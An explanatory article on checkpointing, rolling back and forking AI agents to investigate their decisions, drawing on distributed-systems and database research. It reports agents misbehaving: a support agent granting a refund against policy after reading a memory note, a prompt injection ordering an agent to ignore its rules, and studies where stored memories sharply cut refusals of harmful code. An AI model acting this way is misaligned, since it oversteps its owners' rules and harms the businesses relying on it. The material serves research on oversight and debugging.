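# Snapshots and forks of AI agents: capturing an agent's whole state and rerunning copies to find out why it acted

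## What an AI agent's state consists of and why one would copy it

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop and can use tools. The model itself only turns text into more text, so a second program, the harness, runs the loop and the tools. The harness sends the model text and checks the reply for a request to use a tool, such as a database search, a computer command or a payment. If there is one, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a finished answer. The text sent in each call is the context, which contains the developer's instructions, the messages so far and the results of earlier tool calls.

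An agent's state is everything at a given moment that could change what it does next. A simple program's state is more or less the memory of one computer, but an agent's is spread over machines with several owners. Engineers who manage to record all of it at one moment can start copies of the agent from that record, change one thing in each copy and see which change makes it act differently. The idea goes back to work on distributed systems and databases that began in the 1970s. Researchers now use it to undo agents' mistakes and to find out why agents acted as they did.

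Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer its customers. A customer asks for a $30 refund for a kettle she bought five months ago, and says one of the shop's staff promised it to her last week. Nobody did, and the shop accepts returns for only 30 days, so the agent should refuse. The agent looks up the order in the shop's database. It then fetches a note from a separate memory service, which it wrote after an earlier case, that small refunds earn good ratings. It instructs the payment provider to refund the $30 and sends the customer a friendly confirmation. The shop's owner wants to know why the agent granted the refund.

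### The parts of the state

The company that trained the model hosts it. The shop pays for each call and stores only the model's version name and a few sampling settings, chiefly the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Answering customers does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The model changes when its owner puts a new version behind the same name, or when the shop switches to another. Some chance remains even at temperature zero. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), a paper on tracing agents' failures to particular steps, attributes this to the arithmetic of shared servers. Computers round their sums, so the order of the additions affects the result, and that order can depend on how many requests the server is handling together. Shah adds that some of the newest models may not accept a temperature setting.

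The harness keeps the context on the shop's computers. The context grows with each message and tool result, and when it gets too long, a harness may replace the older part with a summary. The model retains nothing between calls, so anything it needs to know about this customer has to be in the context. For an agent that only talks, the context is almost the whole state. *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that such an agent's entire world is its conversation log, so saving the log saves the state.

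The refund agent also has a memory store, a database or file that keeps information from one conversation to the next. An outside service runs this store, which changes whenever the agent writes a note. Other agents of the same shop may write to it too. Only a few notes reach the context at any one time, and which ones are selected matters as much as what they contain. *Memorix* (2026), a proposal for managing such selections, observes that most systems assemble a new subset at each use, so two related tasks can receive different fragments even when the model and rules are the same. A record of the store therefore doesn't show what the agent read.

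An agent's state also includes its tools. The harness holds their definitions, short descriptions the model uses to work out what it can ask for. The permissions behind them, such as the key that lets the agent order refunds and the limit on their size, are stored partly by the shop and partly by the services that check them. A developer changes the definitions by editing them, and an administrator can withdraw a permission at any time. If the shop revoked the agent's refund key yesterday, a copy made from last week's record should presumably not get it back. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, records messages, tool descriptions and permissions in its checkpoints. When it starts a copy, it compares the recorded permissions with the current ones and removes any that have since expired or been revoked. It also discards actions that were still pending at the checkpoint. Both rules are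 sensible for safety, but they make it harder to find out why the agent acted as it did last week, because the copy can differ from the original before anyone has deliberately changed anything.

Many agents, especially coding agents, work on local files and start other programs. Careful developers confine this work to a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine, and nearly every command changes something in it. Files are easier to copy than running programs, which have working memory, a current position in the code and open connections. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes an agent that copies a Python program while the program is connected to a database. The copy gets its own memory and files, but both programs keep writing to the same tables unless someone also copies the database.

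The rest of the state belongs to others, and in the refund case the damage is there. The order is in a database and the money is with the payment provider. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring agents' surroundings, distinguishes remote state by who owns it. The service provider owns it, and the agent can read or change it only through the operations the provider offers. Few providers offer an operation that restores everything to how it was at, say, 14:05. Remote state also changes without the agent. While the agent is composing its reply, the warehouse ships parcels and other customers place orders.

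Files, programs and remote services together make up the agent's environment, that is, whatever its tools can read or change.

### Snapshot, rollback and fork

A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a stored record of state from which execution can resume. Rollback means returning a running agent or its environment to an earlier snapshot. Forking means starting a separate copy from a snapshot without altering the original. A snapshot's recovery boundary is the set of components it records and restores. Everything a rollback leaves untouched is the outside world. For the shop, this includes the payment provider's ledger, so the shop can't get the $30 back by restoring its own machines.

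Xu and colleagues distinguish three ways to return an agent to an earlier point. The first is to start from the beginning and repeat every recorded command. This needs no stored copy, but it takes longer the further the agent had got, and if the commands included ordering a refund, it would order the refund again. The second is to load a stored snapshot, which is faster but takes up storage. The third is to undo the steps one at a time, starting with the last, using a compensating action for each, such as a refund for a payment. This fails when a step can't be reversed, and they say many can't, including file deletion and network traffic.

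Most people who build snapshot and fork systems want to improve their agents' results, and explaining the agents' behavior is a secondary goal, if it is one at all. An agent that can return to an intermediate point can try another route without redoing the work that went well. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Xu and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 30.6% to 3.4% when they removed the agent's ability to explore. Snapshots are also commonly used to repair damage after an agent has deleted the wrong files or written nonsense into a calendar.

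What a system restores depends on these purposes. When Guo and colleagues' system rolls an environment back, it deliberately leaves the agent's context unchanged so that the agent can see the failed attempt and avoid repeating it. This works well for repair, but it would ruin an experiment on the refund, because the restored agent would start with a record of having already paid. An experiment needs the context from the same moment as everything else. Guo and colleagues also warn that capturing local and remote state independently can produce a snapshot of an environment that never existed.

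### What a transcript leaves open

The shop already has a complete transcript of the message, the order, the note, the refund, and the confirmation. It records what happened and in what order, but at least three explanations fit it equally well.

The customer's message may have caused the refund. In Shah's example, a support agent receives a message with a hidden order to ignore its rules and pay a full refund. A false claim about a promise could have a similar but milder effect. The old note may also have caused the refund. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a collection of tests for how accumulated memories affect agents, includes a similar case in which an agent treats past small refunds as a general way of saving costs. It proposes to approve disputes under 15 or 20 yuan (two or three dollars) without investigating them. Finally, the refund may have been due to chance, since the same model with the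 same context might refuse nine times out of ten and approve the refund once.

Reading the transcript more closely will not settle this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label assigned by reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. Blaming the step at which the money moved does not help either, because in Shah's example that call only carries out a decision made one step earlier. Language models have done badly at reading transcripts and naming the step that caused the failure. The best of them was about 14% accurate on the benchmark that Shah cites.

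Running copies of the agent can help the shop find out why it paid the refund. Suppose the shop has a snapshot from just after the agent fetched the note and just before it decided. It starts 20 copies with nothing changed, 20 in which the customer's message lacks the sentence about the promise, and 20 in which the note is missing. If 15 of the unchanged copies pay, 14 of those without the promise and 2 of those without the note, then the note is the main cause. If only one of the unchanged copies pays, the refund was mostly bad luck, although the note may still have made it possible. If removing either the note or the promise stops the copies from paying, the refund required both.

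The unchanged copies are the placebo continuations. Without them, the results from the changed copies are hard to interpret, because a copy that refuses after the shop has removed the note might have refused even with the note in place. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a procedure for testing which of an agent's actions caused a failure, also reruns the original action for each replacement action, at the same step and through the same mechanism, with five continuations of each.

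Where to delete the note depends on when the snapshot was taken. In this snapshot the agent has already read the note, so its text is in the context, and deleting it from the memory service would change nothing. With a snapshot from a minute earlier the deletion would work, but the service might then return a different note in its place, and the shop would have changed two things. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore distinguish the history that the agent sees, the state of its environment, and the state of its running processes, which includes, for example, the position in a stream of random numbers. Their rule is to alter the history and hold the other two fixed.

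The other is that copies can spend real money. Sixty copies run to find out why $30 went missing could pay out another $1,800 if they have a live connection to the payment provider. Shah's demonstrations avoid this by giving the agent imitation tools, but the copy's environment then differs somewhat from the original's.

### The hope that people attach to copying

Some optimists about whether advanced AI will stay under human control base part of their case on the fact that AI systems are software. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, calls neural networks "white boxes" because their developers have "full read-write access to their internals", whereas a parent or teacher can only work on a child's brain from outside. That essay is mostly about training, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights directly. Later in 2023, *AI is easy to control*, by Belrose and Quintin Pope, put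 the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% and added a point about experiments. It argued that one can test an AI system with and without an intervention as often as one likes: "Each time the AI's “memories” can be reset, making the experiments perfectly reproducible". The essay contrasted this with psychology. A person who is asked the same question twice remembers the first time, so psychologists have to compare different people and hope that the differences average out.

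The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected almost immediately. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he argued that the claim holds only for systems that do not learn as they go. An AI that learned continuously, as brains do, would have different weights after reading the morning newspaper, and every earlier experiment on it would be open to question. Taken alone, this objection seems answerable, since one could save the weights before the AI reads the newspaper and treat them as another part of the state to record. Byrnes granted that language models do not have this problem, because their weights stay fixed.

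For agents that exemption looks weaker than it did in 2023, because an agent can change considerably while its weights stay the same. The best evidence comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, a coding agent worked through a set of programming tasks three times, wrote down strategies for itself, and was then tested on requests for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of them without the strategies and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. Another experiment gave seven leading models invented records of past cases in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, with 40 test cases across sales, service, medicine and finance. Several of the strongest models took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, while none of the models took it without the records.

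One of their simulations closely resembles the kettle case. A service agent dealt with customers for 100 rounds, and its safety held steady until round 60, then collapsed. The logs showed that shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings.

These figures do not show how often real agents go wrong in this way, since the researchers wrote many of the records to be tempting. The test on harmful code also compares having strategies in memory with having no memory, so some of the drop might come from simply having a long text about something else in the context. Repeating the test with a neutral text of the same length would check this. Even so, the behaviour differed in each comparison although the weights were identical.

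This poses some difficulty for the optimists' argument, because if much of what drives an agent lies in notes, permissions and other people's databases, access to the weights alone isn't enough to rewind it. The company that has the weights of the refund agent's model doesn't have the shop's orders. The shop has the orders and the context but no access to the weights, and neither controls the payment provider's ledger. Pope and Belrose could reply that all of this is still software, and that somebody can copy each piece. But it would take experiments to find out whether anybody can copy all the pieces from the same moment, and closely enough that the copy behaves like the original.

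## Recording a consistent state of many machines, 1975 to 1985

Asking the harness, the memory service, the order database and the payment provider to save their state at exactly 14:05 would not copy every part of the refund agent at the same moment, because their clocks disagree. A typical crystal-controlled clock runs fast or slow by up to about one part in a million, according to Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). Two such clocks can drift almost 0.2 seconds apart in a day, which is long enough for a payment to go through. The machines can correct their clocks by exchanging messages, but messages take a varying time to arrive, so some error always remains. "The state right now" therefore has no exact meaning for machines without a shared clock.

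Lamport's way out was to define before and after without using clock time at all. He described a system as a set of processes, each of them a sequence of events, that communicate by sending messages. In the refund case the harness, the memory service, the order database and the payment provider can each count as one process. An event *a* happened before an event *b*, written *a* → *b*, under three rules:

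1. If *a* and *b* belong to the same process and *a* comes first, then *a* → *b*.
2. If *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is the receipt of that message, then *a* → *b*.
3. If *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, then *a* → *c*.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. The agent's request for the refund happened before the provider's payment, because a message links them. The payment happened before the confirmation to the customer, because the provider's reply reached the harness before the harness sent her anything. If someone in the warehouse scans a parcel in the meantime, the scan is concurrent with the payment as long as no chain of messages connects the two.

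Lamport also reads *a* → *b* as meaning that *a* could have affected *b*, whether or not it did. The agent looked up the order before it asked for the refund, so there is an arrow from the lookup to the refund even if the lookup made no difference to the decision. Someone looking for the refund's causes can rule out every event that has no arrow to it, but needs an experiment to find out which of the remaining events mattered.

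The same paper shows how to number events so that whenever the arrow runs from one event to another, the first has the lower number. Each process keeps a counter that goes up with every event and writes its value on every message it sends. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past that value. Sorting by these numbers, with a fixed rule for ties, puts all events into one sequence. The order of concurrent events is arbitrary, and another set of counters could have put the parcel after the payment instead of before it. Someone reading a log sorted this way may therefore think the order of two events mattered when nothing in the system depended on it.

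### Consistent cuts

A snapshot of several processes covers each one's history from the beginning up to the point where that process saved its state. Together, the events in these histories are called a cut. A cut is consistent if, for every event it contains, it also contains every event that happened before that one. This always holds within a single process, so only messages between processes can break it. If the cut contains the receipt of a message, it must also contain the sending, or it would include an effect without its cause.

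Suppose account A holds $100 and account B holds $50, on different machines, and A sends $30 to B. The true total is $150 throughout. What an auditor finds depends on when each machine records its balance:

| A's record | B's record | Money on its way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100, before sending | $50, before receipt | none | $150 |
| $70, after sending | $50, before receipt | $30 | $150 |
| $70, after sending | $80, after receipt | none | $150 |
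| $100, before sending | $80, after receipt | none | $180 |

The total is $180 because the $30 is counted twice. A's record shows its balance before the $30 left, and B's shows its balance after the $30 arrived, so the two accounts never held those balances at the same time.

If A records $70 and B records $50, the balances add up to $120 and $30 seems to be missing. The cut is still consistent, because a payment can have left A without yet having reached B, but the record is incomplete until someone adds that payment. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, call such a payment an in-transit message. They add that if a system guarantees delivery, anyone who restores the saved state must also make the message available to its receiver. Without the message, the restored system would lose the $30.

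### The domino effect

The easiest way to get a snapshot is to let each process save its state whenever convenient and look for a consistent combination afterwards. Brian Randell of Newcastle University described how this can fail in 1975, three years before Lamport's paper. Randell and Xu (2025) recount in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* that a single error could make a whole group of interacting processes lose all ability to recover, which Randell named the domino effect.

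The shop could run into it with only two components. Suppose the harness saves the agent's context at 14:02 and 14:10, and the memory service saves its notes at 13:58 and 14:06. At 14:13 the harness crashes and restarts from its 14:10 save. The agent wrote a note at 14:11, but the restored harness has no record of it, so the memory service has to go back to 14:06. The 14:10 context includes a note that another of the shop's agents added at 14:07, which the restored memory service no longer has, so the harness has to go back to 14:02. The 14:06 save contains a note the agent wrote at 14:04, which is now undone, so the memory service has to go back to 13:58. Despite having four saves, the shop has lost at least eleven minutes of work to a crash that came three minutes after the latest save of the context.

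Randell, Lee and Treleaven (1978) used the term "recovery line" for a usable combination of states, meaning a set of states that might all have existed at the same moment. In their example, three processes have each saved their state three times since a common starting point. If process 1 fails, it returns to its latest save and the others continue. If process 2 fails, process 1 must also go back, to its second save. If process 3 fails, all three must return to the start, and none of the nine saves can be used.

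This matters even without a crash. If each service makes its own backups, the latest consistent combination of backups may date from well before the customer wrote, which is too early for an experiment on the refund decision.

The alternative is to coordinate the saves. Randell's group proposed "conversations", in which processes that are going to interact each save their state on entering a joint activity, and none may leave until all are ready. In a simpler scheme that Elnozahy and colleagues describe, a coordinator tells every process to stop. Each process clears its channels of messages, makes a provisional save and reports back. Once all have reported, the coordinator tells them to make the saves permanent. Every process can then restart from its latest save, and older saves can be deleted. The drawback is that all the processes must stop while this happens, which a shop with other customers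 would probably not accept for its order database.

According to the survey, a snapshot needs to include only the processes that have exchanged messages with the initiator, directly or through others, since the last checkpoint. It can leave out a payroll system that has had no contact, even indirectly, with the refund agent.

### The Chandy-Lamport algorithm

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) showed how to record a consistent cut while the system keeps running. Lamport later recalled that Chandy posed the problem to him over dinner, and that by the next morning each had found the same solution. The paper compares the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds that is too wide for a single picture. Several photographers have to take pictures at slightly different times and piece them together, and they can't stop the birds from moving.

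The algorithm makes fairly strong assumptions about the channels, the one-way connections between processes. A channel loses no messages and delivers them in the order sent, though each may take any finite time to arrive. A process can record only its own state and the messages it sends and receives.

For one channel, let *n* be the number of messages the sender had sent when it recorded its state, and let *m* be the number the receiver had received when it recorded its own. A consistent cut requires *n* ≥ *m*, and messages *m* + 1 to *n* are then in transit. The recording that gave $180 has *n* = 0 and *m* = 1, so it is inconsistent. The recording with $30 on its way has *n* = 1 and *m* = 0, so message 1 is in transit.

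The receiver has no direct way to find out *n*, so the sender marks the place. Immediately after recording its state, it sends a marker, a special message with no effect on the system's ordinary work. Messages ahead of the marker left before the sender's recording, and messages behind it left afterwards. The whole procedure goes as follows:

1. Any process may start. It records its own state and sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else on them.
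2. A process that receives a marker and has not yet recorded its state does so at once. It records the channel that brought the marker as empty, and then sends markers on all its own outgoing channels, again ahead of any further messages.
3. After recording its state, a process lists the messages that arrive on each incoming channel that has not yet brought a marker. When the marker comes, the process closes the list, and that list is the recorded state of the channel.
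4. A process is finished when it has recorded its state and received a marker on every incoming channel. The processes then pass on what they have recorded, so that one of them can put the pieces together.

Suppose B starts the snapshot just after A has sent the $30. B records its balance of $50 and sends a marker to A. When the marker arrives, A records its balance of $70, records the channel from B as empty, and sends a marker back, which travels behind the $30. B receives the $30 first and records it as in transit, then receives the marker and stops recording the channel. The snapshot consists of $70 at A, $50 at B and $30 in transit, and neither account had to stop working while it was taken.

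Now suppose A starts before sending the money. It records $100, sends its marker, and then sends the $30. The marker gets to B first, so B records its balance without the $30. The total could come out at $180 only if the money overtook the marker, which is why the channel has to keep messages in order. For channels that don't, Elnozahy and colleagues mention attaching the marker to every message a process sends after its save, so that a receiver can save its own state before it handles the message.

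One process may start the recording, or several may start it independently. The recording ends in finite time if no marker stays in a channel forever and every other process can be reached through channels from at least one that started it.

### A recorded state that may never have occurred

The algorithm can record a state that the system was never in. Chandy and Lamport show this with a small example, adapted here to the two accounts. A records $100, sends its marker, and then sends $30 to B. While the marker and the $30 are still travelling, B sends $10 to A, which leaves B with $40. A receives the $10. Then A's marker reaches B, and B records $40, records the channel from A as empty, and sends its own marker back. Because A received the $10 after recording its own state but before B's marker arrived, A records the $10 as in transit.

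The snapshot therefore records $100 at A, $40 at B and $10 on its way to A. The total is right, but the accounts were never in this state, because A had already sent the $30 and held only $70 by the time B sent the $10.

Chandy and Lamport proved that the snapshot is still meaningful. The system could have gone from the state in which recording began to the recorded state, and from there to the state in which recording ended.

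The proof works by reordering events. An event is early if it happened before its process recorded its state, and late if it happened after. A late event may come immediately before an early one, as when A sent the $30 (late) and B then sent the $10 (early). The two events must belong to different processes, because each process's early events all come before its late ones. The early event also cannot be the receipt of a message that the late event sent. A marker went ahead of that message, so the receiver would have recorded its state before the message arrived, making the receipt late. Since neither event depends on the other, they can be swapped without affecting later events. Repeating such swaps puts every early event before every late one, and the state between the two groups is the recorded state. One swap is enough in the example. If B had sent its $10 first, the accounts would have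 held $100 and $40, with $10 in transit, before A sent its $30.

Chandy and Lamport wanted this mainly to detect stable properties, which are conditions that stay true once they become true. One example is deadlock, where processes wait for each other and none can proceed. If the recorded state has a stable property, the system has it when the recording ends. If the recorded state lacks it, the system lacked it when the recording began. Whether the provider has ever received a request to refund this order is also a stable property. The theorem gives no such guarantee for conditions that can stop being true, such as the note being in the memory store while the order is still marked as too old for a return, since the shop can delete the note or correct the order.

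### The refund agent as a distributed system

Suppose the shop's refund tool also marks the order as refunded in the database, and the agent writes "refund issued" in its memory store after receiving the tool's result. The database update happens before the tool result, which happens before the note. A snapshot that includes the note but has the order database from before the refund contains an effect without its cause, like the $180. A copy started from that snapshot would find the refund in its notes but not in the database. It might pay again or ask a member of staff. Either way, the shop would be studying a reaction to a contradiction that the original agent never faced.

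The reverse order can be consistent. If the database saves its state after the refund and the harness saves the context before the tool result arrives, the cut is consistent and the result is in transit. The snapshot has to include that result, and the restored harness has to receive it. Otherwise the harness waits indefinitely or, if it retries the call, would order a second refund.

Agents are easier to snapshot than the general case of 1985 in one respect. The loop waits for each tool result, so there are usually none of the agent's own tool calls under way between steps. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model of agent rollback that draws on Chandy and Lamport. Its checkpoints have no separate component for messages in transit, for a similar reason: the agent systems studied save at coarse boundaries. Omitting that component seems reasonable for one agent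 making one tool call at a time, but it is less safe when tools run in the background or when other agents and employees write to the same services.

The markers themselves can't be used with an agent that calls outside services, because the algorithm needs every process to follow its rules. A payment provider has no reason to record its state and send markers when a customer wants a snapshot. A single database can usually give a consistent view of its own contents, which database engineers call snapshot isolation, but that view isn't coordinated with the state of the services around it. Because many services cannot take part in a snapshot, Guo and colleagues route the agent's calls to them through a proxy.

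The assumptions about channels don't always hold either. Requests sent over separate internet connections can arrive out of order. When a request times out, the harness can't determine whether the request or only the reply was lost. Elnozahy and colleagues note that in a system with unreliable channels, recovery can ignore a lost message, since the network might have lost it anyway. That is good enough for restarting a service after a crash. But in an experiment on the refund, a copy that gets a timeout where the original got a tool result is responding to different input.

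Some messages never pass through the system. Lamport gives the example of a person who enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on another computer. The system may put the second request first, because nothing inside it connects the two. This could easily happen in the refund case if the customer reads the agent's confirmation and phones the shop, and an employee then edits her order. A snapshot could include the edit but not the confirmation that led to it, and still pass every test on recorded messages. Lamport showed that no method can prevent this using only events inside the system. The people involved would have to pass a timestamp along, or the machines would need sufficiently accurate physical clocks, which some later databases use for their snapshots.

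Even a consistent snapshot may not be what an investigator needs. Elnozahy and colleagues say that recovery only requires restoring a state that could have occurred in a correct run, but the shop's owner is asking about the run that did occur. Suppose an employee marks the kettle order "no refund" at 14:01, another agent writes a note praising small refunds at 14:02, and the refund agent reads both at 14:03 and grants the refund anyway. No message connects the mark and the note, so a valid snapshot may contain the note without the mark. According to the theorem, the true later state can still be reached from that snapshot, but only if the employee marks the order again, and nobody will do that for the copy. The copy would see the note but not the mark. If it paid the refund, the owner might blame the note, even though the original agent had paid despite a clear instruction.

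How often this would happen depends on how long the recording takes. If markers cross the system in a few milliseconds, very few concurrent changes can happen during the recording, and the recorded state will nearly always be one that occurred or very close to one that did. Separate backups taken minutes apart leave time for many more changes, and nothing guarantees that they form a consistent cut.

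Recovery and investigation also require different handling of bad content. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a consistent snapshot of an agent can still contain a document that failed validation, or a plan whose assumptions are out of date. A recovery system should probably refuse to continue from such a state, but someone investigating why the agent went wrong should keep the outdated plan unchanged, because it may be the cause.

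An older technique, log-based recovery, gets closer to what did occur. In this technique, which the survey also covers, each process periodically saves its state and also logs every event whose outcome it could not have predicted, such as the arrival of a message. Replaying those events in their original order from the last save rebuilds the actual state, if the log has all of them. For an agent, these events include every model reply and every tool result. The harness handles both, so the shop can rebuild the context exactly. But the employee's mark on the order went straight into the database, so the harness's log records it only if the agent read the order afterwards.

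## Databases, machine images and actions that cannot be undone, 1981 to 2015

The order database probably has its own record of the employee's mark, because databases keep logs too. A typical log entry records which row changed, its old and new values, and the time. The database uses these entries to carry out transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that take effect together or not at all. A transaction commits if it succeeds. If it aborts, the database goes back through the log and restores the old values.

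*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) compares data storage with bookkeeping. Accountants correct a wrong entry by adding another rather than erasing it, so the books hold the whole history of the business. Early computer systems did much the same, partly because writing a new tape was easier than changing the old one. Disks then let programs overwrite a single value in place, and most systems did so for speed.

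### Several versions of each row

Some designers wanted to stop overwriting values. In the fullest proposal Gray discusses, by David Reed of MIT, every value carries the period for which it was valid. The kettle order would be "delivered" until 14:03 and "refunded" from then on, and a program that looks up the order as of 14:02 would get "delivered". An accountant could look up the books as of the end of the year in the same way.

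Old versions also protect programs that read while others write. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) shows that even in a single database, a program that adds up two balances while $40 moves from one to the other may miss the $40 or count it twice, as the auditor of accounts A and B could.

Their paper defined snapshot isolation, which prevents both errors. Each transaction gets a start timestamp and reads only data that other transactions had committed by then, plus anything it has written itself. When it is ready to commit, it gets a commit timestamp later than any the database has issued. It may commit only if no other transaction that committed between its two timestamps wrote to the same data. Otherwise it aborts. This rule is called first-committer-wins. The program that adds up the balances now reads either both old balances or both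 new ones, and never has to wait for the transfer to finish.

An investigator can use the same mechanism to read past data, because a transaction may have a very old start timestamp. Berenson and colleagues note that such a transaction aborts if it tries to update anything that has changed since then. A copy of the refund agent could therefore read the orders as of 14:02, but it would need a separate database to mark the kettle as refunded. Databases usually delete old versions of the data after a while to save space, so an investigator who arrives a month later may find only the current values.

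### Write skew

Under snapshot isolation, agents that share a database can together break a limit that each of them checked. Suppose an agent gives parts of a job to two sub-agents with a shared budget of $100. Each sub-agent records its spending in its own row of a table and is told to keep the total within the budget. Sub-agent A reads a total of zero, concludes that it can spend $60, and writes $60 in row A. Sub-agent B reads the same total from the same snapshot and writes $60 in row B. Both commit because neither wrote to the other's row, and they have spent $120.

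Berenson and colleagues named this kind of anomaly write skew. They also describe a similar one, in which a rule limits a set of tasks to eight hours in total. Two transactions each find seven hours taken and add a one-hour task, bringing the total to nine. Neither outcome is serializable, meaning that no order of running the transactions one at a time could have produced it. If the sub-agents had run one at a time, the second would have found $60 already spent and stopped.

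One fairly simple remedy is to have both sub-agents update a common row that holds the total, so that the first-committer-wins rule aborts one of them. Database researchers later found ways to add the missing checks to snapshot isolation itself.

Write skew can mislead someone who investigates by rerunning copies. If the owner restores the empty table and reruns either sub-agent A or sub-agent B alone, that agent spends $60 and obeys the rule. The overspending returns only if both run together and each reads the table before the other has committed, so an investigator who tested one agent at a time would find no fault in either.

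### Reading several databases as of one time

The shop's data may well be in more than one database. If each keeps old versions, the owner could read them all as of the same time T, but the snapshots may not match if the databases' clocks disagree. Suppose the refund tool enters a refund in the accounts database at 14:03:00.000 and marks the order as refunded in the order database 5 milliseconds later. The order database's clock is 50 milliseconds slow, so the mark gets the timestamp 14:02:59.955. Anyone who reads both databases as of 14:02:59.980 finds a refunded order but no refund in the accounts. The cut is inconsistent because it contains an effect without its cause, even though each database's snapshot is valid on its own.

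Any T in the 45 milliseconds between the two timestamps gives this result. If the tool makes one refund a second, a T chosen at random has a 4.5% chance of splitting one. At 20 refunds a second, it splits 0.9 refunds on average. An investigator is unlikely to choose T at random, because the moment of interest is usually right next to the writes in question. If the order database's clock were fast instead, the owner might find a refund in the accounts and an order without the mark, which is consistent. A clock error is dangerous when it exceeds the gap between two related writes and runs in the wrong direction.

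*Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2012) describes how Google handled this in a database spread over data centres around the world. Its clock service, TrueTime, returns an interval guaranteed to contain the true time. Most of its time servers have GPS receivers and the rest have atomic clocks, because the two fail for different reasons. The other machines each check several time servers every 30 seconds. Between checks, each machine allows for a drift of 200 microseconds a second in its own clock, which is 200 times the figure Lamport gave for a typical crystal. The error bound therefore rises from about 1 millisecond after each check to about 7 milliseconds before the next.

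Spanner then gives a committing transaction a timestamp at or after the late end of the current interval, and withholds the result until the early end of the interval has also passed that timestamp. With an error of 4 milliseconds, the wait is about 8 milliseconds, after which the timestamp is in the past everywhere. If the refund tool waits for the refund to commit before it marks the order, the mark must get a later timestamp, whichever machine handles it. Anyone who reads the data as of some time T and sees the mark will therefore also see the refund.

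The guarantee holds even when the customer reads the confirmation and phones the shop, prompting the employee's edit. The refund committed before she could read about it, so the edit gets a later timestamp even though no message inside the system connects the two. But the guarantee covers only data in Spanner, and only while the error bound holds. The payment provider and the memory service have their own clocks, and a timestamp from either may have no error bound.

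### Crash-consistent and application-consistent backups

A cruder option is to copy the disks. A crash-consistent backup contains what a disk held at one instant, as if the power had been cut. Databases can generally start from such a copy because they are designed to recover from power cuts. When a database starts, it reads its log, redoes committed changes that had not yet reached the data files, and undoes changes from transactions that never committed. If the log and the data files are on separate disks, the copies must come from the same instant, or this recovery may fail.

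If a program stops partway through writing a file, other programs may find half a file, and whatever was only in working memory is gone. A harness that writes the context to disk only at the end of each conversation would lose the whole conversation about the kettle if it stopped before the end.

For an application-consistent backup, the backup software signals each program to finish its current operation, write its memory to disk and pause. The copy then starts cleanly if every program supports the request. Most people want this from a backup, but it is less suitable for an investigator who needs the moment just before a decision, because the agent may pass that moment while its harness finishes the current operation.

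### Outputs that a rollback cannot reach

Suppose the harness saves its state at 14:00, the agent orders the refund at 14:03, and the harness crashes at 14:04. The agent restarted from the 14:00 state has no record of the refund. Because the model's replies are partly random, the agent may now send the customer a rejection after she has received the money.

Elnozahy and colleagues call this the output commit problem and credit it to Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini, who described it in 1985. Before a system sends output to the outside world, it has to make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later, because it can't erase a printed character or retrieve money that a cash machine has paid out.

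One answer is to delay the output. With checkpoints alone, every output has to wait for a new checkpoint of all the processes involved, and Elnozahy and colleagues call this delay the main disadvantage of coordinated checkpointing. Logging shortens the wait. In the patent on Strom and Yemini's method, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, processes keep working while they log incoming messages in the background. Each message carries a short list of the earlier messages it depends on, and the system releases an output only when all the messages that output depends on are in permanent storage. The refund agent would only need to log the model's reply, and everything that led to it, before requesting the refund.

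Gray has a stricter rule for actions that nobody can undo: put them on a list and carry them out only when the transaction commits. This works for a cash machine, where handing over the money ends the transaction. But an agent often needs the result of an action before it can choose the next one, and it can't report that a payment succeeded while the payment is still on the list. Delay also protects only against failures. If the owner decides the next morning that the refund was a mistake, the transaction has already committed and the payment has gone out.

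Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observe in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* that when a timeout leaves a payment in doubt, the sender has little choice but to resend the request. Resending is safe only if the service is idempotent, meaning that a repeated request has no further effect. The usual method is an idempotency key, a unique number that the sender attaches to the request. The service stores the key with the result and returns the stored result if the same key arrives again. In 1981, Gray had already proposed numbering actions so that a system could discard duplicates.

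Without such a key, the sender can compare the balance before and after the request. If the balance is unchanged, the sender repeats the request. If it has changed by the right amount, the payment probably went through. If it has changed by any other amount, Stonebraker and colleagues say, the sender cannot tell what happened.

Keys work only if the second request is the same as the first. A restored agent that calls the model again may ask for $25 instead of $30, or the harness may generate a new key, and the provider will then make a second payment. Services also tend to delete old keys. In an experiment, copies that reuse the original key could all receive the original's stored result without paying anyone, but only if they request the same refund and the provider still has the key.

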